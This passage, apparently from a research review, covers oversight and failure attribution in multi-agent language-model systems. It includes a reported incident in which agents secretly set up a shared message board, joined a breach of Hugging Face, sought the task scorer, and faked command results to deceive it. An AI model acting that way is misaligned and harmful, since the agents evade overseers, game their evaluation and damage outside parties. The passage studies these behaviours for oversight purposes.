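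These points come from different authors, none of whom argues that teams should do without explicit roles. Together they make a reasonable case that a specification is worth the effort only if it gives the overseer information that the conversation does not.

### Why a prompted role does not bind

Suppose a prompt begins "You are the verifier. Check every price before the plan goes out." The model receives this along with the task, the earlier messages and the tool outputs, all of which affect what it is likely to write next. The role description makes checking more likely, but a later message such as "We are short of time" may make it less likely.

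JaCaMo records a violation if company E ignores its duty as bricklayer, but if the verifier in a language-model team approves a price without checking it, the log contains only an approval and the team carries on as usual.

Developers can use the software around the model to enforce parts of a role. A verifier without an editing tool cannot edit the plan, whatever is in its prompt. A program could also hold back the plan until the verifier has opened the page with the prices. A role written only in the prompt differs from one enforced by software much as the written ban on collusion differs from the enforced rules. When a role is only in the prompt, an overseer should treat it as a possible cause of the agent's behaviour and test whether it had that effect.

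Cemri, Pan and colleagues list disobeying a role as one kind of failure in MAST (2025), their taxonomy for language-model teams. Applying this label requires comparing the agent's behaviour with its role description, so the record must include the agent's prompt. The label doesn't show why the agent disobeyed. It might have followed a conflicting message, lost track of its role in a long conversation or received an unclear description. MAST analyses whole runs, In and colleagues note, so it cannot test whether a method finds the step where things went wrong.

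### Identical words from a different source

A model's response to a statement also depends on where the statement appears in its input. The software labels each part of the input as the model's own reasoning, a user's message, a tool's reply and so on. Developers also call these labels roles, but they identify the source of the text, not a position in a team such as verifier. Pakhomov and Nijkamp experimented with these labels and found evidence that models correct outside claims more readily than their own.

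In that experiment, from *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave nine models arithmetic and logic problems. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's reasoning and kept only the problems where the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions they also added an exact copy of the claim as a user's message, a tool's reply or a stored memory. A judge model counted a correction only if the answer explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

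| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

At least one outside label produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. In the other two, the models already corrected most of the errors in their own reasoning. The increase does not seem to come mainly from the extra copy, because a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points.

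However, the final answers hardly changed. The models often reached the right result without mentioning the wrong one. This weakens the case for relying on readable reasoning, because an overseer who saw "5 × 16 = 96" in a transcript might think the model had used that result when it had silently recalculated.

The experiment suggests that an agent in a team could change its behaviour for a reason that a record of roles and message texts would not show. Suppose a software update means that the verifier receives the searcher's findings as tool replies instead of user messages. If the verifier behaved like Llama-3.3-70B in the arithmetic task, it would then point out far fewer errors, even though its role, its model and the findings were the same. The overseer would need a record of the source labels to notice that they had changed.

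The experiment also offers evidence on whether instructions reliably control a model's behaviour. Developers train models to give some sources priority over others. On problems they could solve, the models adopted a false claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. But when Chen, Su and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to treat its memory as true and not to verify it, the rate rose to 70%. They conclude that giving one source priority over another is a learned behaviour that other instructions can override.

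These results come from single agents, with about 30 problems per combination. The models had already failed to correct themselves on these problems, so the rates do not show how common such failures are in ordinary work. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

### TraceElephant and the decisive step

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested more directly which parts of a record help with failure attribution, which means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Much of the earlier work used Who&When, the same collection that Nguyen and colleagues used. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gathered it from 127 language-model systems. Its logs contain what the agents wrote but not the prompts and context each agent received. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate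 that for at least 21% of its 184 failures, developers could not reliably identify the responsible agent and step from such logs.

Their own collection, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems:

| System | How it works | Tasks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | Assembles a new team for each task | Research and general questions | 85 |
| Magentic-One | An orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists | Research and general questions | 91 |
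| SWE-Agent | One agent with planning, coordination and tool-use functions | Software repair | 44 |

SWE-Agent is a single agent, so in its runs the "responsible agent" is one of its functions. A program placed between each system and its language model recorded every request and reply.

Chen, Wang and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable:

*t*\* = min {*t* : every feasible continuation after step *t* ends in failure}

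They interpret this definition based on the agents' roles. If a later agent has the job of catching an error, the run remains recoverable until that agent misses it. Suppose the searcher invents a ticket price at step 3, and the verifier, whose role includes checking prices, approves it at step 5. Step 5 is decisive, and the verifier is responsible. If no agent had the job of checking prices, step 3 would be decisive and the searcher would be responsible.

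The answer can therefore depend on the organisation even when the messages are the same. It also concerns responsibility more than causation, since the searcher's invented price contributed to the failure in both teams. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would reverse the failure. Correcting the price at step 3 would do so, which makes the searcher responsible in either team. A method could do well under one definition and badly under the other.

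Three people with experience debugging such systems labelled the failures in TraceElephant. Before they discussed uncertain cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Removing parts of the record

Chen, Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to attribute the failures. It could search the record with simple tools and had the correct answer to the task, or the test results in the case of software repair. The researchers compared its accuracy with different parts of the record missing:

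| Record | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Without metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Without the inputs to each step | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Without metadata or inputs | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The metadata are mainly the list of agents with their prompts and tools, the system's architecture and the task instruction. Removing them lowered agent-level accuracy by 9 points, or about 20 of the 220 failures, and step-level accuracy by 7 points. The model lost accuracy in the same way when it read the whole record at once instead of searching it.

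This is good evidence that organisational information helps, but the test did not isolate its effect. The researchers removed the task instruction along with the roles, and a model may miss an error simply because it has no statement of the task. This would exaggerate the value of organisational information. The inputs to each step also contain role-specific prompts and usually the task, so the model could recover some of what the researchers had removed, which would hide part of that value. A cleaner experiment would keep the task instruction and delete the role descriptions everywhere.

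The metadata helped much less without the inputs. Adding the metadata to a record of outputs alone raised accuracy by only 2 points each for agents and steps. Perhaps knowing the verifier's job is of little use without also seeing what information it had when it approved the price.

Even with the complete record, GPT-4o named the wrong step in about 70% of cases. When it wasn't given the correct answer to the task, it did worse, naming the right agent in 59.1% of cases and the right step in 26.1%. In Magentic-One, it found later errors more often, identifying 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Most of Magentic-One's failures begin early, when the orchestrator plans and assigns the work, and their effects may appear only much later. GPT-4o is an old model, and the best current models may do considerably better.

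Chen, Wang and colleagues also let the model replay a suspected step with an instruction that steered the agent away from the error. This raised step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, but agent-level accuracy only from 65.9% to 66.7%. The model's check covered only the next three steps, so it could show whether the agent's immediate behaviour improved but not whether the team would have succeeded.

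### Higher scores and planted errors

Several newer methods improve on earlier results with Who&When. Wang and colleagues' system, DCFA, first graphs how the steps depend on one another, then uses a language model to predict how the outcome would change if certain steps had been correct. It raises step-level accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) first narrow down the part of the run that matters, and they report a gain of up to 24.27%. *AgenTracer* trains a small model on failures from replayed and deliberately damaged runs and reports a gain of up to 18.18%.

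These are best cases against different baselines, so they do not show which method is best. Chen, Wang and colleagues found no released code for AgenTracer, and when they tried to reproduce it, they could not match its published figures. Long runs are particularly difficult. In the original Who&When experiments, as cited by Wang and colleagues, step-level accuracy averaged around 15% for runs of 10 steps and fell to nearly zero for runs approaching 100.

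DCFA's corrected runs are also only the language model's predictions of what would have happened, and a mistaken prediction can lead the model to attribute the failure to the wrong step. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this by actually replaying the step.

Researchers can be surer which agent caused a failure if they plant the error themselves. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) built 12,326 failed runs, each by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. *ReCast* (2026), which uses this collection, reports that Liu, Xi and colleagues kept an injected error only if it turned success into failure, and that each run is labelled with the agent, the step and one of 18 kinds of error.

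Such labels have a much firmer causal basis than labels based on a reader's judgement. They could still be wrong if the team would have failed by chance anyway after the same beginning. Unaltered replays would help detect such cases. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. A collection of this kind represents failures with one clear cause better than failures in which several agents each acted slightly unwisely.

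### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree about what caused a natural failure. In and colleagues had three experts examine 289 failed runs and mark every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the marked steps, 56.1% were marked by only one expert, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first and blames a step that departs from this, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code.

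In and colleagues argue that language models scored badly in earlier studies because those studies accepted only one answer. They had models rank the steps, then scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the experts' ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs of a hand-designed team and 0.79 on runs of automatically assembled teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. The models clearly find relevant steps. But a partly correct ranking still earns credit, so these scores do not show that the models would be good at naming a single decisive step.

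The experts marked steps independently and did not share a view of the correct strategy. TraceElephant's annotators shared a definition that took roles into account, and they agreed fairly well. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies asked for different judgements and measured agreement differently. Still, a written role could settle some disputes. If the searcher's role required it to consult the web before anyone wrote code, both analysts could judge it by the same standard. Researchers could test this by giving half of the experts the role specification and checking whether they agree more often than the rest.

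### From the failing agent to the cause of its change

Suppose the experts do agree, and the answer is "the verifier, at step 5". The overseer now has a place to look. But if the verifier caught invented prices all last week and approved one today, its role cannot explain the change, because it had the same role on both occasions. Something else must differ, and the overseer can find it only if the record contains the relevant detail:

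| Possible change since last week | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Someone shortened the verifier's prompt | The version of the prompt |
| The software now delivers findings as tool replies | The source label of each input |
| The orchestrator asked for a quick answer | The messages the verifier received |
| The operator switched to another language model | The version of the model |
| The verifier now receives a much longer conversation | The complete input to each step |

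Each of these calls for a different repair. Failure attribution compares a failed run with a corrected one, which the overseer may have to imagine. To explain why the verifier checked last week but not today, the overseer has to compare a run from each time. They can then list the differences and replay today's step with each one undone.

Failure attribution also begins only after something has failed, so it can miss a change in an agent's behaviour. If the verifier stopped checking prices last Monday but the searcher happened to get every price right, the team succeeded each time and there was no failure to attribute. An agent can also be responsible for a failure without having changed. The verifier may never have checked a price because its designer gave it the job but no tool for opening the ticket site.

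## Large and changing agent societies

An overseer of a three-agent team can read two runs in full and list every difference between them. With more agents this soon takes too long, because any agent may have influenced any other. Among *n* agents there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

possible pairs, which makes 28 pairs for 8 agents and 719,400 for 1,200. Most pairs in a large society never interact, but the overseer doesn't know in advance which ones did.

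### Summarising by role

Grouping agents by role can reduce the work. If the 1,200 agents share six roles, there are only 21 relationships to summarise, 15 between different roles and 6 within a single role. The summary might show that coordinators sent testers twice as many requests on Tuesday as on Monday. An overseer who wants to know why one tester slowed down on Tuesday can start with those requests.

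However, the extra requests may all have gone to a different tester. A summary by role can also hide a change altogether. If 200 testers each ran 50 tests on Monday, and on Tuesday half of them ran 70 and the other half ran 30, the average would still be 50 although every tester's behaviour had changed. Comparing each agent with its own past would reveal this, for example by counting the testers whose total changed by more than 10. The overseer also needs the individual records behind the summary, because nobody can explain a single tester's behaviour later if the logging system saves space by storing only totals for each role.

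### Interaction outside the specification

A summary by role can cover only recorded interactions, and agents may interact in ways their operator never planned. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces how about 1,200 of these agents came to share a message board. By 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had taken part in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

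The agents all installed software from the same internal store. The store did not keep their activity separate, so an agent could see traces of others at work. Agents could also create folders there and put short messages in the folder names. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible created a folder whose name asked for ideas. Others replied in the same way, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

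The instructions set up 1,200 separate agents with no roles towards one another. An overseer who read only those instructions could not have explained why an agent with its own task began to run experiments for other agents.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done and why. They had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, did most of the reading. To check that they had the right transcripts, the investigators picked 100 random messages and searched for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely writer for 6 more.

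The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time and estimated the other times from those. When they hid known times and estimated them the same way, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An overseer could therefore trust the order of most events, but not all.

To find the agents' reasons, the language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the breach during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

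| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
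| Helping their peers | 21 |

Orders from other agents therefore account for only a minority of the decisions to join. The board may still have influenced the rest, because agents used it to share what they had found and what they were attempting.

The agents wrote down these reasons themselves, and the investigators did not have time to check the classification in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents involved, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators could not query the model behind the other 95%, so they could not replay one of its runs without the board to see whether the agent would still have joined. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a replay could show whether the impossible task or its peers' example would have been enough by itself.

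The choice of transcripts also greatly affected how much activity they covered. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts selected for signs of the intrusion, which contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The later set included the agents whose transcripts referred to the board, and covered just over 90% of the activity there. Selecting records by channel also helps include agents that only gave advice or passed on files. A random sample would have been a poor substitute, because 30 agents drawn from 1,200 would have only a 2.5% chance of including the one that opened the board.

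In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the results of commands as small tests of a method for deceiving the scoring program. An operator can prepare for such cases by keeping a log, on a machine the agents cannot reach, of every read and write to a shared resource and which agent made it.

### Norms that nobody wrote down

The agents on the board soon developed rules for working together. They posted "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a proposal, and an "owner" had charge of a shared file or project. In one case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the plan. To an overseer who did not know the convention, the agent would seem to have given up its plan because of one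 word from a stranger.

Agents did not always follow these rules in a meaningful way. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. The log can also contain a proposed rule that never took effect. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox and announced it on the board, but no other agent used it. About five hours later a different agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time the practice spread. The overseer therefore has to find out when other agents began to act on a rule, as well as when somebody first proposed it.

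In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how such conventions form under controlled conditions. Most of their populations consisted of 24 copies of one language model. At each step a program picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see only its own last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a population.

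The agents rarely matched at first, but eventually they all used the same letter. This happened within 15 rounds for three of the four models and took longer for Llama-2-70b-Chat. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter.

Some letters won more often than others, even when no agent had preferred them at the start. With a choice between Q and M, a Llama-3.1-70B agent without any history chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is compatible with no preference. But its reaction to two failed interactions depended on the letters:

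| First interaction | Second interaction | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chose M, partner chose Q | Chose Q, partner chose M | M in 84.8% of trials |
| Chose Q, partner chose M | Chose M, partner chose Q | Q in 45.1% of trials |

The two histories are mirror images, so an agent that treated the letters equally would have the same percentage in both rows. The difference gives M an advantage from the third interaction on, and each successful match on M makes the agents more likely to choose M again. An overseer who tested one agent without a history would not learn why the population settled on M.

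Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions. They started with a population in which every agent remembered only one letter, and added committed agents that always chose the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. Llama-3.1-70B populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

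The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, but newer experiments show the same dependence on the pair of conventions. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, used four openly available models and a mathematical model of large populations. With one of the models, based on DeepSeek-R1, a committed group of 3% could replace one convention with another, but the reverse change needed more than 63%. The threshold also varied with population size until the population was large enough. They also found that a population can reach a new convention through an intermediate one. An overseer who compared only the old and final conventions could miss the group that started the change.

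In all these experiments, any two agents could meet. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) instead gives agents fixed connections and places the committed agents among the best connected, among the least connected or at random. If their position matters, overseers have a reason to record who can talk to whom.

Agents that all behave alike may not have a convention in this sense. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six models reached agreement as early as the test could detect it. For five of them, all of the first twenty interactions were matches on the first name in the list. The agents seem to have shared a habit from the start, so they had nothing to negotiate. Flint Ashery and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the list for each agent. An overseer can check for a shared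 habit by giving the choice to single agents with no history.

Suppose the agents do have a convention, and one of them switches from Q to M. It may never have met a committed agent, only others that had already switched. The explanation then has to cover both what the agent saw in its recent interactions and how its partners came to use M. The overseer can test the first part by showing the agent the same history with the M's changed to Q's. For the second part, the overseer needs a log of who met whom. The benchmark study includes such a log for one run, in which six committed agents, 25% of the population, overturned a convention in 162 interactions. In that log, each failed match with a committed agent gave an ordinary agent an opportunity to switch.

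### Roles and norms that change during a run

A written specification can also change while the agents are working, and an explanation that uses the wrong version can name the wrong cause. In an invented example from the house-building project, the painter is working indoors on Wednesday. At 10:00 the designer replaces version 1 of the task order with version 2. At 11:00 the plumber reports a leak, which reopens the plumbing task, and the window fitter comes in to replace a cracked pane. The painter stops at 11:05.

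| Condition for interior painting | Version 1 | Version 2 | True at 11:05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbing finished | required | not required | no |
| Electrical system finished | required | required | yes |
| Exterior painting finished | required | required | yes |
| No other company in the rooms | not required | required | no |

A program that compares organisational states would conclude that the painter stopped because of the leak if it used version 1, and because of the window fitter if it used version 2. Version 2 was in force, so the second explanation is correct if the painter takes its duties from the organisation. An overseer who believed the first explanation would hurry the plumber, but the painter would still be idle after the repair if the fitter had not left.

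But the painter's program might have copied the task order when it joined the project and never checked for updates. In that case the leak did stop the painter, even though version 1 was no longer in force. The record therefore needs to include when each version took effect and when each agent received it. The designer should also specify whether duties that began under the old version continue under the new one.

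Unwritten conventions also change over time. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, an agent announced on the message board that "go" messages would need a cryptographic signature from then on. An agent that ignored an unsigned "go" on 12 July was probably ignoring its colleagues, but one that did so on 14 July may have been following the new rule, provided it had seen the announcement. Leadership changed as well. One coordinator sent nearly 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when others were directing much of the work. An overseer who treated it as the leader throughout would wrongly look to it as the source of later assignments.

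The overseer may also want to know why the designer changed the rules. Yan and colleagues report from research on human organisations that an organisation may have to adapt to a change in its surroundings, or its managers may have new ideas about how to run it. In the painting example, the designer might have written version 2 in response to complaints about footprints on wet paint, or to get a faster schedule. If the designer stored a note with the new version explaining the change, the overseer would know the reason.

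### Effects that no agent intended

In Yan and colleagues' example of falling productivity, operators postpone a task and a manager follows a new procedure. The case is also difficult because an overseer with complete records and the right version of the rules may still find that every agent behaved sensibly.

To see how this can happen, suppose that the postponed task is preparing parts, which operators now do in the afternoon because urgent jobs fill their mornings. The manager used to release orders throughout the day. Under the new procedure, it releases them once, at noon, and only if the parts are ready. The invented figures show how many products the factory would make per day in each case:

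| | Orders released all day | Orders released at noon |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts prepared in the morning** | 100 | 98 |
| **Parts prepared in the afternoon** | 97 | 80 |

The operators' change alone leads to 3 lost products and the manager's alone to 2, but together they lead to 20. The combination causes the other 15 losses because parts that are ready in the afternoon have to wait until noon the next day. The operators would cite their urgent work and the manager would cite the new procedure, but neither would mention the delay that the two changes cause together, and both may be unaware of it.

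Replays with each change undone separately, and then with both undone, would reveal this effect. They would also show that undoing either change recovers most of the loss. The replays alone would not determine which change to undo, because that depends on which matters more to the organisation.

A milder version of this happened at OpenAI before the main message board existed. On 4 July the software store had an outage, which METR attributes to the volume of the agents' activity rather than to any one agent. The outage led to a security investigation, and on 6 July OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages that earlier agents had left there. An agent that started on 7 July therefore found no board, for a reason unrelated to its instructions.

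According to the research that Yan and colleagues review, people tend to explain the behaviour of a crowd of unrelated shoppers by their situation, such as a sale, and that of a group of friends shopping together by what the friends want to do. The agents on the board fit both descriptions. Many arrived because they had impossible tasks, but they then took up common projects. An explanation of why hundreds of agents began looking for ways to cheat should mention the impossible tasks. To explain why one of them risked its own task for an experiment, the overseer also has to look at what that agent wanted to do for the group.

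### Agents that belong to someone else

OpenAI ran all of the agents in the incident and could share their transcripts. In an open system, each owner controls its own agent's program and records. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) contrasts teams of agents that one developer coordinates with agents that many people deploy independently on the internet. The main example of the latter is Moltbook, a social network for agents that run on the OpenClaw software. Moltbook had more than 770,000 registered agents, and about 90,700 were active during the period one study examined. Those active agents could form about 4.1 billion different pairs.

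OpenClaw agents can also install new abilities from a public registry with over 10,700 entries. If an agent's behaviour changes, the cause may be an ability it recently installed, and only its owner may be able to check.

These societies have few institutions that could supply the missing information. Ruan used the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory to list 64 functions that institutions should perform in such a society, and found public evidence for at most 19% of them in the OpenClaw ecosystem. The estimate ranges from 17% to 30% under different assumptions. It depends on one author's judgement and on Parsons's theory, but it agrees with the simpler observation that no central organisation keeps a record of these agents' roles and duties.

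The overseer then has to rely on the participants' reports, which may conflict even if all of them are honest. Yan and colleagues add that an explainer may have to withhold confidential information. Participants can also misunderstand events in which they were central. The agent that opened the message board apparently believed that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, and did not realise how much the others were following its example.

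An organisation can make records a condition of entry, for example by requiring every agent to sign its messages and keep copies. The agents on the message board tried signatures themselves, and by the end of 13 July at least 19 of them had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. A signature shows that whoever holds the key wrote the message, so it can settle a dispute about who said what. It does not show that the message is true or who the holder is. At least one agent appears to have trusted a signature without checking it, so an overseer should verify signatures rather than assume the recipients did.

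If an owner refuses to share records, the overseer can still test the agent from outside. Suppose a tile supplier's agent used to send company E a quote within a minute but now declines every request. The supplier's owner blames a shortage of tiles, while company E suspects the cause is its late payment in January. The overseer asks company E and company A, which has always paid on time, to request quotes for the same tiles on the same days. If the agent sends quotes for 19 of company A's 20 requests and 1 of company E's 20, a general shortage cannot explain the refusals.

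This does not prove that the late payment was the cause, because the two companies differ in other ways. Company E may place smaller orders, or the supplier may be saving its stock for regular customers. The overseer could recruit more companies, some with late payments and some without, and match them by size and by how often they buy. Unlike in a replay, the overseer cannot restore the supplier's agent to an earlier state between requests. Each request becomes part of the agent's history, and after several similar requests the agent may respond to the pattern instead of the customer. Using many companies that each make only one or two requests would reduce this problem.
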